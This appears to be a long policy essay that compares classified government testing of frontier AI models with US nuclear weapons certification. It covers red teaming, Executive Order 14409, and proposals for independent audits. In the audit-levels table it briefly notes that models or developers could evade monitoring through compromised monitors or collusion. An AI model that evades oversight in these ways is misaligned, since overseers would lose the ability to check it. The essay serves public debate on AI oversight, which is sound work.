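# Can secret government testing of frontier AI become as credible as nuclear weapons certification?

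## How nuclear weapons are certified and how AI models are tested in secret

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in a test in 1992. It has kept thousands of weapons since then, and every year the directors of its three weapons laboratories report to the president on whether those weapons are still safe and would still work. The evidence behind the reports is secret. Since 2023, Britain and the United States have built up government testing of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, which is also largely closed to outsiders. Government specialists examine the models for abilities that could do serious harm, often before companies release them. Presidents and members of Congress have acted on the nuclear laboratory directors' assessments for three decades. AI testing is newer and differs in other ways too, and whether people outside government have comparable reason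 to trust its results is a more recent question.

### Certifying weapons without exploding them

During the Cold War, the laboratories could settle a doubt about a weapon design by setting off a device underground. The government stopped these tests with a moratorium in 1992 and replaced them with a programme called stockpile stewardship, which the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, now runs. The programme relies mainly on non-nuclear testing and computer simulation, according to Sandia Lab News' *Yearlong evaluation process verifies weapons' reliability* (2023). Engineers study how materials and components age, test the parts they can test without a nuclear explosion, and simulate how the whole weapon would behave. They reach a judgement from these results using quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), which compares how far a weapon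 is from failure with how uncertain that distance is.

The programme produces two official statements. Certification is a formal statement that a weapon type will work as required and is safe. The annual assessment is the laboratory directors' report on the state of each type already in the stockpile. Laboratory staff sometimes call the annual process "certification" too.

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, are responsible for the nuclear explosive part of each weapon. Sandia, which has sites in both states, is responsible for the non-nuclear components. It does most of its non-nuclear testing at a laboratory beside the Pantex weapons plant in Amarillo, Texas, and at the Tonopah Test Range in Nevada.

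US law requires each laboratory director to complete an assessment every year. In September 2023, after a year of work by staff across Sandia, its director, James Peery, signed the laboratory's assessment letter and sent it to the Secretary of Energy, the Secretary of Defense and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments. The letter then goes to the president, who sends it to Congress. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore write their own letters, as does the commander of US Strategic Command, the part of the military that would have to use the weapons. Reviewers inside and outside Sandia check the information in its letter, and the law also provides for red teams, groups assigned to challenge an assessment to find its faults. The directors must also address whether any problem they have found calls for a return to explosive testing. The public sees almost none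 of the technical content but knows that the letters exist, who signs them and where they go.

Some insiders think the end of explosive testing has been no loss. In *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal*, written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, a former chief scientist of the NNSA argues that the country understands its weapons better now than it did in the testing era. The old tests used specially instrumented devices rather than the exact weapons the military deployed. The laboratories usually designed the tests to succeed, so they learned little about where failure would begin. And an explosion could show that a device worked without showing much about why. These points are reasonable, but they come from someone who helped run the programme, and much of the data that would support them is classified. Readers without a security clearance have to accept the conclusion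 largely because of the author's credentials.

### Testing AI models before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because it is general-purpose, its developer cannot list everything it can do. A model that writes good software may also be able to find and exploit flaws in other people's software, and nobody knows how well until somebody tests it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before the model's release.

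Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has done this work since November 2023. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept its initials. An early account of its methods, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, covers four kinds of test:

- Automated question sets, which another AI model marks against a rubric that experts have written.
- Agent tasks, in which the model gets software tools and has to carry out a series of steps, for example breaking into a practice computer system to find a hidden piece of text.
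- Expert red teaming, where specialists spend time with the model and probe both its abilities and the safeguards meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests.
- Uplift trials, experiments that compare how well people do a dangerous or related task with and without the model's help.

The institute planned to use them in tiers. Automated tests would come first, taking one to two weeks including checks and reporting. A worrying result would lead to another one to two weeks of more manual work. If the result was serious, full red teaming would follow, perhaps with an uplift trial, which could take several more weeks. Much of the manual effort goes into elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompts and further training.

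British testing has never been wholly secret. By the time of that account, AISI had reported results for four large language models and published Inspect, the software in which it writes its tests, for anyone to use. It also considered the science "too nascent" for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. That was an early judgement about a field that moves quickly, but it matters because the testers themselves were turning down the role of certifier, which the nuclear laboratories perform.

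The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It made its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release, but they left out the other frontier developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they also did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

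CAISI filled part of that second gap on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that had not been released. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can learn little about whether a model could help with an attack if it refuses to. The tested model therefore often differs from the one customers will use, much as the instrumented devices in Nevada differed from the weapons in the stockpile. Experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce.

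Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models will be tested in classified environments. In its announcement, NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing. It is not public how many of the evaluations have taken place in classified environments.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that changed the basis for part of this work. The Federal Register published it in full as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order concerns the defence of government computer networks. Section 3, on frontier models, is short, and its details matter more than press summaries suggest.

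The opening sentence assigns the work to three officials and sets a deadline of 60 days. The officials are the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The three officials must consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, among others. CAISI does not appear in the order.

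**Clause (a)** calls for a classified benchmarking process (a standard set of tests) to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The officials must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The clause ends by giving "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult several other officials but does not need their consent. Read strictly, those words could mean setting the threshold, deciding that a given model has crossed it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes them to mean both, so one official would set the threshold and decide which models cross it. That seems the natural reading, since the order doesn't assign the decision about individual models to anyone else.

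Under **clause (b)**, officials are to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can together choose those partners, who get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

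The 30 days therefore run up to a limited release, and the public release may come later. They are a maximum, and there is no minimum. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that an earlier version of the order allowed 90 days. On AISI's early timetable, 30 days would be enough for automated tests and some manual work, but a full sequence, up to expert red teaming and an uplift trial, could take longer. Testers may well be faster now, and a single benchmark for cyber skills takes less time than a general examination, but the Congressional Research Service also raised the possibility that the review would be too short to find the risks.

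Clause (c) bars anyone from reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. Under this order, a developer can stay out of the process, and one that takes part can release a covered model after the 30 days, whatever the testers found. However, the Congressional Research Service reports that the administration had, by other means, required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, so not all of its dealings with developers have been voluntary.

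The White House announced on 3 August that the framework had been completed on time, but would not disclose its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A day later, officials briefed companies on the final version. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions who said the White House had no plan to publish it. Companies that had not been invited did not know what they might be asked to join. The best public clue to the framework's contents came from Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, which expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director spoke about the agency's role in the programme but did not say which developers were taking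 part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

Attempts to make the framework public have produced little. Protect Democracy, a US non-profit, requested records under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four government offices on 1 September, a case it describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Within days the government handed over 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus found nearly everything of substance blacked out, apart from the names of two officials included in the correspondence. The group's lawyers said they would continue the case.

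In December the White House published some terms for a separate arrangement. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had signed a voluntary accord with the president in September, and have now agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies choose the auditors, whose work is separate from the government's testing under the June order. None of the published dates concerns the NSA's benchmark.

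### What the testers are looking for

The laboratories judge a nuclear weapon against two requirements that exist before the assessment starts. The weapon must do what the military has specified, and it must not detonate by accident or without authority. The laboratories assess the same few weapon types every year, so engineers can start from the previous year's findings.

AI testers mostly look for things the developer did not set out to sell. AISI's early list included help with chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber skills, manipulation of people's beliefs, the capacity to act for long periods without human control, and weaknesses in the safeguards. Some of these are abilities, and others are things the model tends to do when left to itself. Most had no specification to test against. The institute thought governments should set thresholds in advance, so that everyone would know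 which result should trigger which response, but it had only begun to work them out.

Nuclear certification affirms that a weapon will work, whereas a reassuring verdict on an AI model is usually a claim that it lacks a dangerous ability. This changes what a failed test means. If a weapon component fails, the engineers have found a fault. A model's failure to break into a practice network is reassuring, but the testers still have to ask whether the model lacked the ability or they did not manage to bring it out.

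Under the June order, the NSA director designates a model as a covered frontier model after finding that it is very capable at cyber operations. Section 3 does not require any official to decide whether the model is fit for release, or even to consider biological weapons or the model's conduct, though the public might reasonably assume that a model tested in secret by the government has been found fit for release. CAISI and AISI have looked at a wider range of risks, but American AI testing has no equivalent of the signed letter from a nuclear laboratory director, which reaches the president and Congress on a regular schedule.

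A model also changes after release in ways that a warhead in storage does not. Developers connect it to new tools or train it further, and outsiders find new ways to get more out of it. AISI therefore favoured testing a model at intervals throughout its life. CAISI's agreements allow for assessment before and after release, while the order provides only the one window.

### Confidential, withheld and classified

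People often call all of this testing secret, but at least three different arrangements are involved.

Contracts and trade secret law protect commercial secrets. A developer lets CAISI examine an unreleased model on condition that the centre does not disclose how the model works. The company owns the secret and can waive confidentiality. The parties can agree to publish a summary, or to give access to an outside academic who signs the same agreement. Anyone who breaks the agreement will usually face a claim for damages.

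Government officials classify information when they judge that its release could damage national security. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may then see it, and unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. A developer cannot waive classification, even for information about its own product. The rule is stricter for nuclear weapons, because under the Atomic Energy Act information about their design is restricted from the moment it exists, without any official's decision. The benchmark and the threshold in the June order are classified. If the NSA director finds that a model exceeds the threshold, the company that built it might be told so without learning what the threshold is.

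The August framework fits neither description, because the White House has simply chosen to withhold it. The order does not make it classified, and much of what it should contain is procedure: how a developer applies, what protections cover its property, and who counts as a trusted partner. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This kind of secrecy is the easiest of the three to reverse and the hardest to defend by citing the danger of disclosure. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that CAISI was told in June to pause its public reports, and much the same is true of that instruction.

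There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. If a test of hacking skill were published, developers would know what to train for, and attackers might learn which weaknesses the government worries about. AISI observed that a detailed account of how a model could lead to harm often needs highly sensitive information about dangerous methods and the people who might use them. One advantage of having a state body do the testing is that it can use intelligence that no university has. But the secrecy also makes it harder for others to judge whether to believe the results.

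### What gives an outsider reason to believe a verdict

Credibility here means the reason people have for believing a verdict when they cannot see the evidence. It differs from accuracy, because a secret test can be excellent without giving the public any reason to trust it. People can also trust a poor test more than they should.

Most people could not follow a weapons simulation or a cyber evaluation even if they had all the files, so they have to rely on experts, and secrecy makes it harder to judge which experts to trust. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He identifies five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use, and secrecy weakens some of them more than others.

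A layperson can first look at the experts' **arguments**. They may not be able to judge the premises, but they can notice whether one side answers objections and the other avoids them. Classification removes almost all of this evidence, because neither outsiders nor the critics who would have raised objections can read the case for a verdict. Experts can still argue publicly about method. The nuclear laboratories have published a good deal of unclassified science, and AISI has described how its tests work. The American framework might have served the same purpose if the White House had released it.

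**Agreement by other experts** is the second kind, and Goldman held that additional experts add weight only to the extent that they reached their views with some independence. Ten experts who all repeat a teacher's opinion add nothing to the teacher's word. Secrecy reduces the number of people who can agree or disagree, and it hides how they reached their opinions. The nuclear system partly makes up for this by having separate laboratories and a military commander write separate letters. Under the June order, several officials advise the one who makes the decision.

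The third kind of evidence is **appraisal by third parties**, who judge the people giving the verdict. Academic credentials are one example. Such appraisal can still work fairly well when the tests are classified, because a cleared reviewer can examine the files and then say in public whether the work was sound. A cleared reviewer is an expert from outside the testing body who has permission to see its secret evidence. People without that access still have to trust the reviewer, but they may have better grounds for doing so. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar arrangement for the June order, in which federally funded research centres would assess the government's evaluation standards. These centres already have secure premises and do not depend on developers for funding.

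An outsider can judge the testers' **interests and biases** without access to the test, by knowing who pays them, who appoints them and what they stand to lose from an unwelcome result. Ordinary classification of technical data does not hide this information, but officials do hide it when they also conceal who is taking part and on what terms. Outsiders know that the companies audited under the December commitments will pay their auditors, so they can discount the findings accordingly. They cannot make a similar allowance for the NSA programme without knowing which developers are in it or what those developers received in return.

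Goldman thought that the last kind, **track record**, might be the best evidence a layperson can get. Most people may not be able to follow an astronomer's calculations, but anyone can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Judging a track record this way requires past verdicts and outcomes to compare them with. The laboratories' overall verdict is known well enough, since the country still relies on the weapons and has not resumed explosive tests, but no nuclear explosion has tested that verdict since 1992. Outcomes are more plentiful for AI models, because customers, criminals and independent researchers all find out what a model can do once it is on sale. However, the public can't compare those outcomes with the NSA's verdicts, because its assessments go only to the developers and researchers officials choose.

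## Three views on whether secret AI testing can be trusted

Officials, lawyers and researchers disagree about how much it matters that outsiders cannot compare the NSA's verdicts with later events. Defenders of closed testing think government specialists can earn the trust of the people who act on their findings, as the weapons laboratories did. Critics of secrecy think a hidden process gives the public too little reason to believe its results, and some also doubt the tests themselves. Advocates of outside checks accept that much of the evidence must stay secret but want someone other than the testing agency to examine it. The groups overlap, and several people who welcomed the NSA's role in June also asked for independent evaluators or more publication.

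### Defenders of closed testing

To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers need to know which of its answers are correct, and US secrecy law binds nearly everyone who knows that. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that a private company would struggle to assess this risk alone. Anthropic therefore took its models to the NNSA, the agency that runs stockpile stewardship. The two later worked with the Energy Department's laboratories to build a classifier, an AI system that separates worrying nuclear text from harmless text. This way of working predates the Trump administration's order. In October 2024 President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

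The argument is similar for cyber operations. The NSA's work gives its staff a good idea of which weaknesses matter. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called the agency the place "where our real computational brains are". He said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access to models usable for hacking, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). When he spoke in May, the NSA was already testing Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from full release because of its cyber abilities. Himes belongs to the opposition party, so he was not simply backing the administration. He also wanted the Commerce Department involved.

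The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has said, "We want access to all the models." He was talking about using models as well as testing them, and DiMolfetta notes that "access" could cover several arrangements. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, goes further than either official and describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the leading models, though CAISI, which has its own record of evaluations, might disagree.

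Defenders also argue that the government needs confidentiality to get access to models. A developer that volunteers a model hands over its most valuable property. A leak could give a competitor the results of very expensive research, or give a criminal a version without safeguards. The June order therefore makes access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property requirements, as quoted in California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. Without this protection, some developers would probably not volunteer their models, and the government would learn less about the models most in need of testing.

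The public can benefit from a test without hearing about it. NIST expects its agreements with developers to lead to voluntary product improvements. A flaw that a company repairs before release can no longer harm customers. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, has described the centre's expanded work with developers as "in the public interest". On this view, officials serve the public by finding problems and getting them fixed, and publishing reports is secondary.

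Publication can also do harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the leading models, has a group working on AI and nuclear threats. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* says that material on the subject may create "information and attention hazards". An information hazard is a true statement that helps someone do damage, and an attention hazard points people towards a danger they might not have considered. The forum releases such material only after experts have reviewed it.

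An episode that became public in December 2026 shows why defenders take this risk seriously. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, though it is unclear whether every company agreed. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The discussions stayed secret from the summer until December, when the NSA issued a public warning and guidelines for companies. If the discovery had been announced in July, foreign intelligence services could have learned where to look before anyone had prepared a defence. VandeHei considers the episode an example of good governance.

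In the same article, VandeHei makes the more surprising claim that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA's scrutiny is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models or his source, and finds it hard to say why officials keep this part of their work hidden. If the claim is true, the testing has more force than the order's voluntary terms suggest. That would reassure anyone who feared the programme had no power, but it would also mean that officials have stopped or delayed products under rules that no outsider has read.

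Defenders of secret testing have their best precedent in stockpile stewardship. Presidents of both parties have relied on secret assessments from the nuclear weapons laboratories. Recognised experts with a legal duty to report produce these assessments, and the laboratory directors sign them. Defenders argue that if the NSA and CAISI developed the same practices, their findings could in time become similarly credible.

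Nuclear weapons certification is strongest as a precedent for trust within government. The president, military commanders and the relevant members of Congress can ask for classified briefings, so they don't have to accept the certification without explanation. Citizens mostly see only that these officials are confident. That may be enough for a nuclear weapon, which only the government will use. But hospitals, banks, schools and foreign customers use AI models, and they have to decide for themselves whether to rely on them.

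### Critics of secrecy

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, writes from the perspective of those customers and citizens. Hickok heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group concerned with fundamental rights. Hickok's complaint is about who evaluates the models, on what terms, and who learns the result. Hickok does not object to the government defending its networks or studying what models can do.

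Hickok compares the June order with the way the United States approves drugs, checks vehicle safety and issues environmental permits. In those fields, agencies publish at least some of their criteria or invite comments on them, and they keep records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Academics and smaller companies cannot find out where the threshold lies, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently. Hickok also thought that freedom of information requests would be no use, and the heavily redacted pages that Protect Democracy obtained do little to contradict this.

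Secrecy of this kind makes mistakes hard to correct. A drug company that disagrees with a regulator can argue that its product meets the published standard. The criteria for AI models are classified, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model will cross the threshold, as Ropes & Gray warned clients in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Hickok adds that even after the assessment, developers without security clearances may not learn how their models scored. Officials could therefore favour some companies over others without anyone noticing.

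The US government wants other countries to buy American AI, but Hickok expects few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify it. Foreign businesses may also hesitate to build on models that the US government could switch off overnight without explanation. This is probably Hickok's hardest point to answer with the stewardship precedent, because the laboratories' letters certify warheads that are not sold to foreign customers.

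Hickok thinks the order should have created a public evaluation standard instead. Officials could have built on CAISI's existing agreements with developers and its work with allied governments. Hickok takes the halt to CAISI's public reports as a sign that the secrecy will spread beyond cyber testing.

Other critics doubt that the agencies have the people to test AI well. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, the administration has cut the staff of the civilian cybersecurity agency by a third and pushed out nearly all of its senior career officials. The NSA has avoided cuts on that scale but lost leaders in what the centre regards as a political purge. Outsiders can see these departures but not the test results, so the departures matter more as evidence than they would in an open programme. But the evidence is indirect, because a small team can be excellent.

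Hickok's argument would hold even if every NSA verdict were right, because the people affected would have no good way of knowing that. Two researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, instead criticize the tests themselves.

#### Borrowed words without the numbers behind them

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they take over the terms of safety engineering but drop the methods that gave those terms their meaning. They are mainly concerned with AI in weapons and other military systems, where a failure can kill people directly, but they also criticise general evaluations of AI models, including the approach of Britain's AISI.

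Khlaaf and Myers West start by asking how safe is safe enough. Engineers distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society is willing to bear, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody has to act. They take this framework from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. For power stations, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk that people already accept in everyday life. He also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure the risk and let others decide how much is acceptable.

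Once a society has a threshold, engineers can test against it. Many industries use Safety Integrity Levels, which state how often a protective function may fail when it is needed. At the lowest level it may fail between one and ten times in 100 demands, and at the highest between one and ten times in 100,000. An engineer then writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

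Khlaaf and Myers West find that AI companies' policies use these terms but don't follow this order of work. A Google DeepMind policy, for example, set targets for a model's robustness on the basis of a safety case. They consider this backwards, because the target should come first and the safety case should then show that the system meets it. The companies also claimed, for example, that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", but didn't define a catastrophe or give a probability. "Red-teaming" has also changed meaning. In computer security it is a staged attack to test whether an organisation can detect and resist intruders. In AI it usually means probing a model for harmful answers, often without saying where the model will be used or what harm would be unacceptable there.

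They compare this with aviation, where a regulator approves a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and no authority certifies vehicles in general. A military commander can therefore learn little from a model's high score on general tasks about whether it can safely help choose targets. They add that secrecy makes the problem worse, because developers keep confidential how they build their systems and the armed forces classify how they use them.

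Their most useful point for the comparison with nuclear weapons is that Cold War engineers, besides keeping secrets, worked with thresholds that elected representatives, regulators and experts had helped to set. But Starr's figures were for power stations, not warheads, so they do not show that the public ever deliberated over the criteria for nuclear weapons.

A defender of government testing could answer that cyber evaluations are meant to find out what an attacker could do with a model, not how often it will fail in a hospital or on a battlefield, and that no engineer can assign a failure rate to an attacker's intentions. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that systematic evaluation of capabilities can be constructive, but deny that it is evidence of safety. They are right that a low score for hacking skill is not evidence about most other ways a model could do harm. They were less convincing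 in April 2025, when they treated dangerous capabilities as speculative. That view is no longer tenable for cyber skills, because Anthropic has since withheld Mythos over its ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws, and other developers have built models with similar abilities.

Khlaaf has also criticised the nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Anthropic's model, Claude, never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier guards against nothing. The NNSA might reply that a capable model could work out restricted facts from unrestricted physics, and it presumably knows whether this has happened. Outsiders can read a specialist's objection but cannot see the evidence that would answer it, which is the problem critics of secrecy describe.

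### Advocates of outside checks

Some experts who supported the order still wanted others to check the government's testing. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects comments from their colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Rosen called classified benchmarks part of an important step forward, but thought confidence in them would depend on balancing security, transparency and congressional oversight. Another contributor, Theo Bearman, saw no role for independent evaluators in the benchmarking process and doubted that government testers could keep up with the number of new models. O'Brien suggested a reserve of experts who already hold clearances and could help in emergencies. The same experts could also review classified tests.

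Two proposals describe in more detail what an outside examiner would do. One concerns the government's standards, and the other concerns the companies.

#### Research centres that assess the government's standards

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, wants the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors of the standards used to evaluate frontier models. These centres work for a sponsoring agency under long-term agreements. Liu suggests four candidates: a national security centre run by the non-profit MITRE, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already know the agencies involved.

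Liu worries that, because the NSA director holds both roles, nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. The centres would provide that expert check. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they gain nothing from a particular verdict. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the programme in which a separate assessor examines cloud computing services before the government authorises them for its own use.

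To assess the standards, the centres would have to see the classified benchmark and the threshold. They would presumably work with the models too, since Liu places them between the developers and the deciding agencies and writes of developers "whose model they would assess". The public would not see the benchmark or the threshold, but it would get published criteria for the "trusted partners" who receive early access. NIST would write these criteria in consultation with the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency.

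Liu admits that an extra assessor requires time and money but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts and technical staff. Time could be a problem if they had to examine every model within the order's 30 days, but much less so if they reviewed the benchmark itself once or twice a year. The benefit to the public would depend on whether the centres could announce their conclusions. If a reviewer found a serious fault but could tell only the NSA, the tests could improve a good deal, but nobody else would have more reason to believe them.

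#### Private auditors who examine the companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, who would check developers' claims about safety and security. The paper has more than 40 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. Some work for organisations that evaluate models and would benefit from more auditing.

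They think outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess themselves, but they do not believe publication alone can solve the problem. Many relevant details are legitimately confidential, and most readers could not interpret them anyway. Financial auditors deal with a similar problem by reading a company's private records and publishing an opinion that investors can rely on. The paper proposes something comparable for AI, with four levels of assurance that depend on how much the auditors see.

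| Level and duration | What the auditors see | What they could establish | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model through a software interface, including its written reasoning; safety filters they can switch off; the company's own statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; anything the company conceals |
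| 2, at least several months | Samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, internal safety documents and past decisions; staff in several departments | Whether the company ran its tests as described, and whether the audited model is the one on sale | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, several years | The inner workings and training data of all models; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or collusion |
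| 4, continuous | Tamper-evident records, the computing hardware, and sites they can inspect without notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as an early goal for the leading companies. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, its authors judged level 3 to be at least very difficult and level 4 not yet feasible.

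Level 4 borrows from arms control, where inspectors have to reassure a government that assumes the other side will cheat. At that level auditors may need security clearances, and the state would probably have to take part. At the lower levels the state would set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish bad ones. The company's board would receive the full report, some regulators might too, and the public would get a summary or redacted version.

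Brundage and colleagues want to keep most of the auditing in private hands, partly because governments find it hard to recruit and keep enough specialists in such a fast-moving field. They also worry that a state that regulates AI, uses it for defence and audits it would have too much power over the technology.

A private auditor of this kind would check the company, not the NSA. After examining an Anthropic model for three months, an auditor could judge the company's safety claims without seeing the classified benchmark. The public would get a second opinion about the model, which is useful if the auditors reached it independently, but would learn nothing directly about how the NSA reached its own. Liu's research centres would examine the government's standards but tell the public little about how a company behaves, so the two schemes would complement each other fairly well.

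Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation of its models will produce meaningful oversight. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies choose. It proposes an independent body to accredit evaluators and provide funding. Brundage and colleagues share some of this concern. At level 3 of their scheme, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditors.

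Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes a more modest reform. Officials could keep their detailed tests classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or general capability, so that developers would know whether their model was under review. Export controls on computer chips already work this way, with public limits on measures such as processor speed. A public screen would remove the problem Ropes & Gray raised without revealing anything useful to an attacker, though it would not show whether the secret tests were any good.

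### Where the three sides agree

All three sides want someone other than the developer to examine the most capable models, and all agree that some of the evidence should stay secret. Hickok accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect, and Brundage and colleagues think many details should remain confidential. The three sides disagree about how much to withhold, and at least some dangerous subjects leave room for openness. In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers, published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it did so through a partnership with "CAISSI", apparently a new name for CAISI.

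No one seriously proposes leaving the government out, either. Hickok wants it to set a public standard, and the private auditing scheme relies on it to supervise the auditors. The NSA's supporters in Congress do not always want the agency to work alone. Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises the NSA's expertise and asks the White House to let CAISI publish where possible.

All three views also treat the nuclear field as a model of seriousness, but they draw on different parts of it. Defenders of closed testing can point to the weapons laboratories. Khlaaf and Myers West admire the risk thresholds of nuclear engineering, and the auditing proposal uses the inspectors who verify arms control agreements as its model. Agreeing that AI testing should be more like nuclear practice therefore resolves very little of their disagreement.

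### Five questions that divide them

1. Do the tests measure what the testers intend? Defenders of closed testing need the answer to be yes, at least for cyber skills, because they ask everyone else to rely on the testers' judgement. Khlaaf and Myers West need it to be no, while Hickok's argument works either way. Advocates of outside checks can live with imperfect tests as long as a competent reviewer can tell a good one from a bad one. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* finds "no settled science of frontier assessment", which is awkward for the defenders and not much easier for an auditor.

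2. What can anyone check the results against? If the NSA privately compares its predictions with real attacks and corrects its methods when it is wrong, its defenders have a good reason for confidence. Critics need such outcomes to be scarce, or to be out of the public's reach. An outside reviewer would need both the outcomes and the original verdicts, with proof that nobody had altered the verdicts afterwards.

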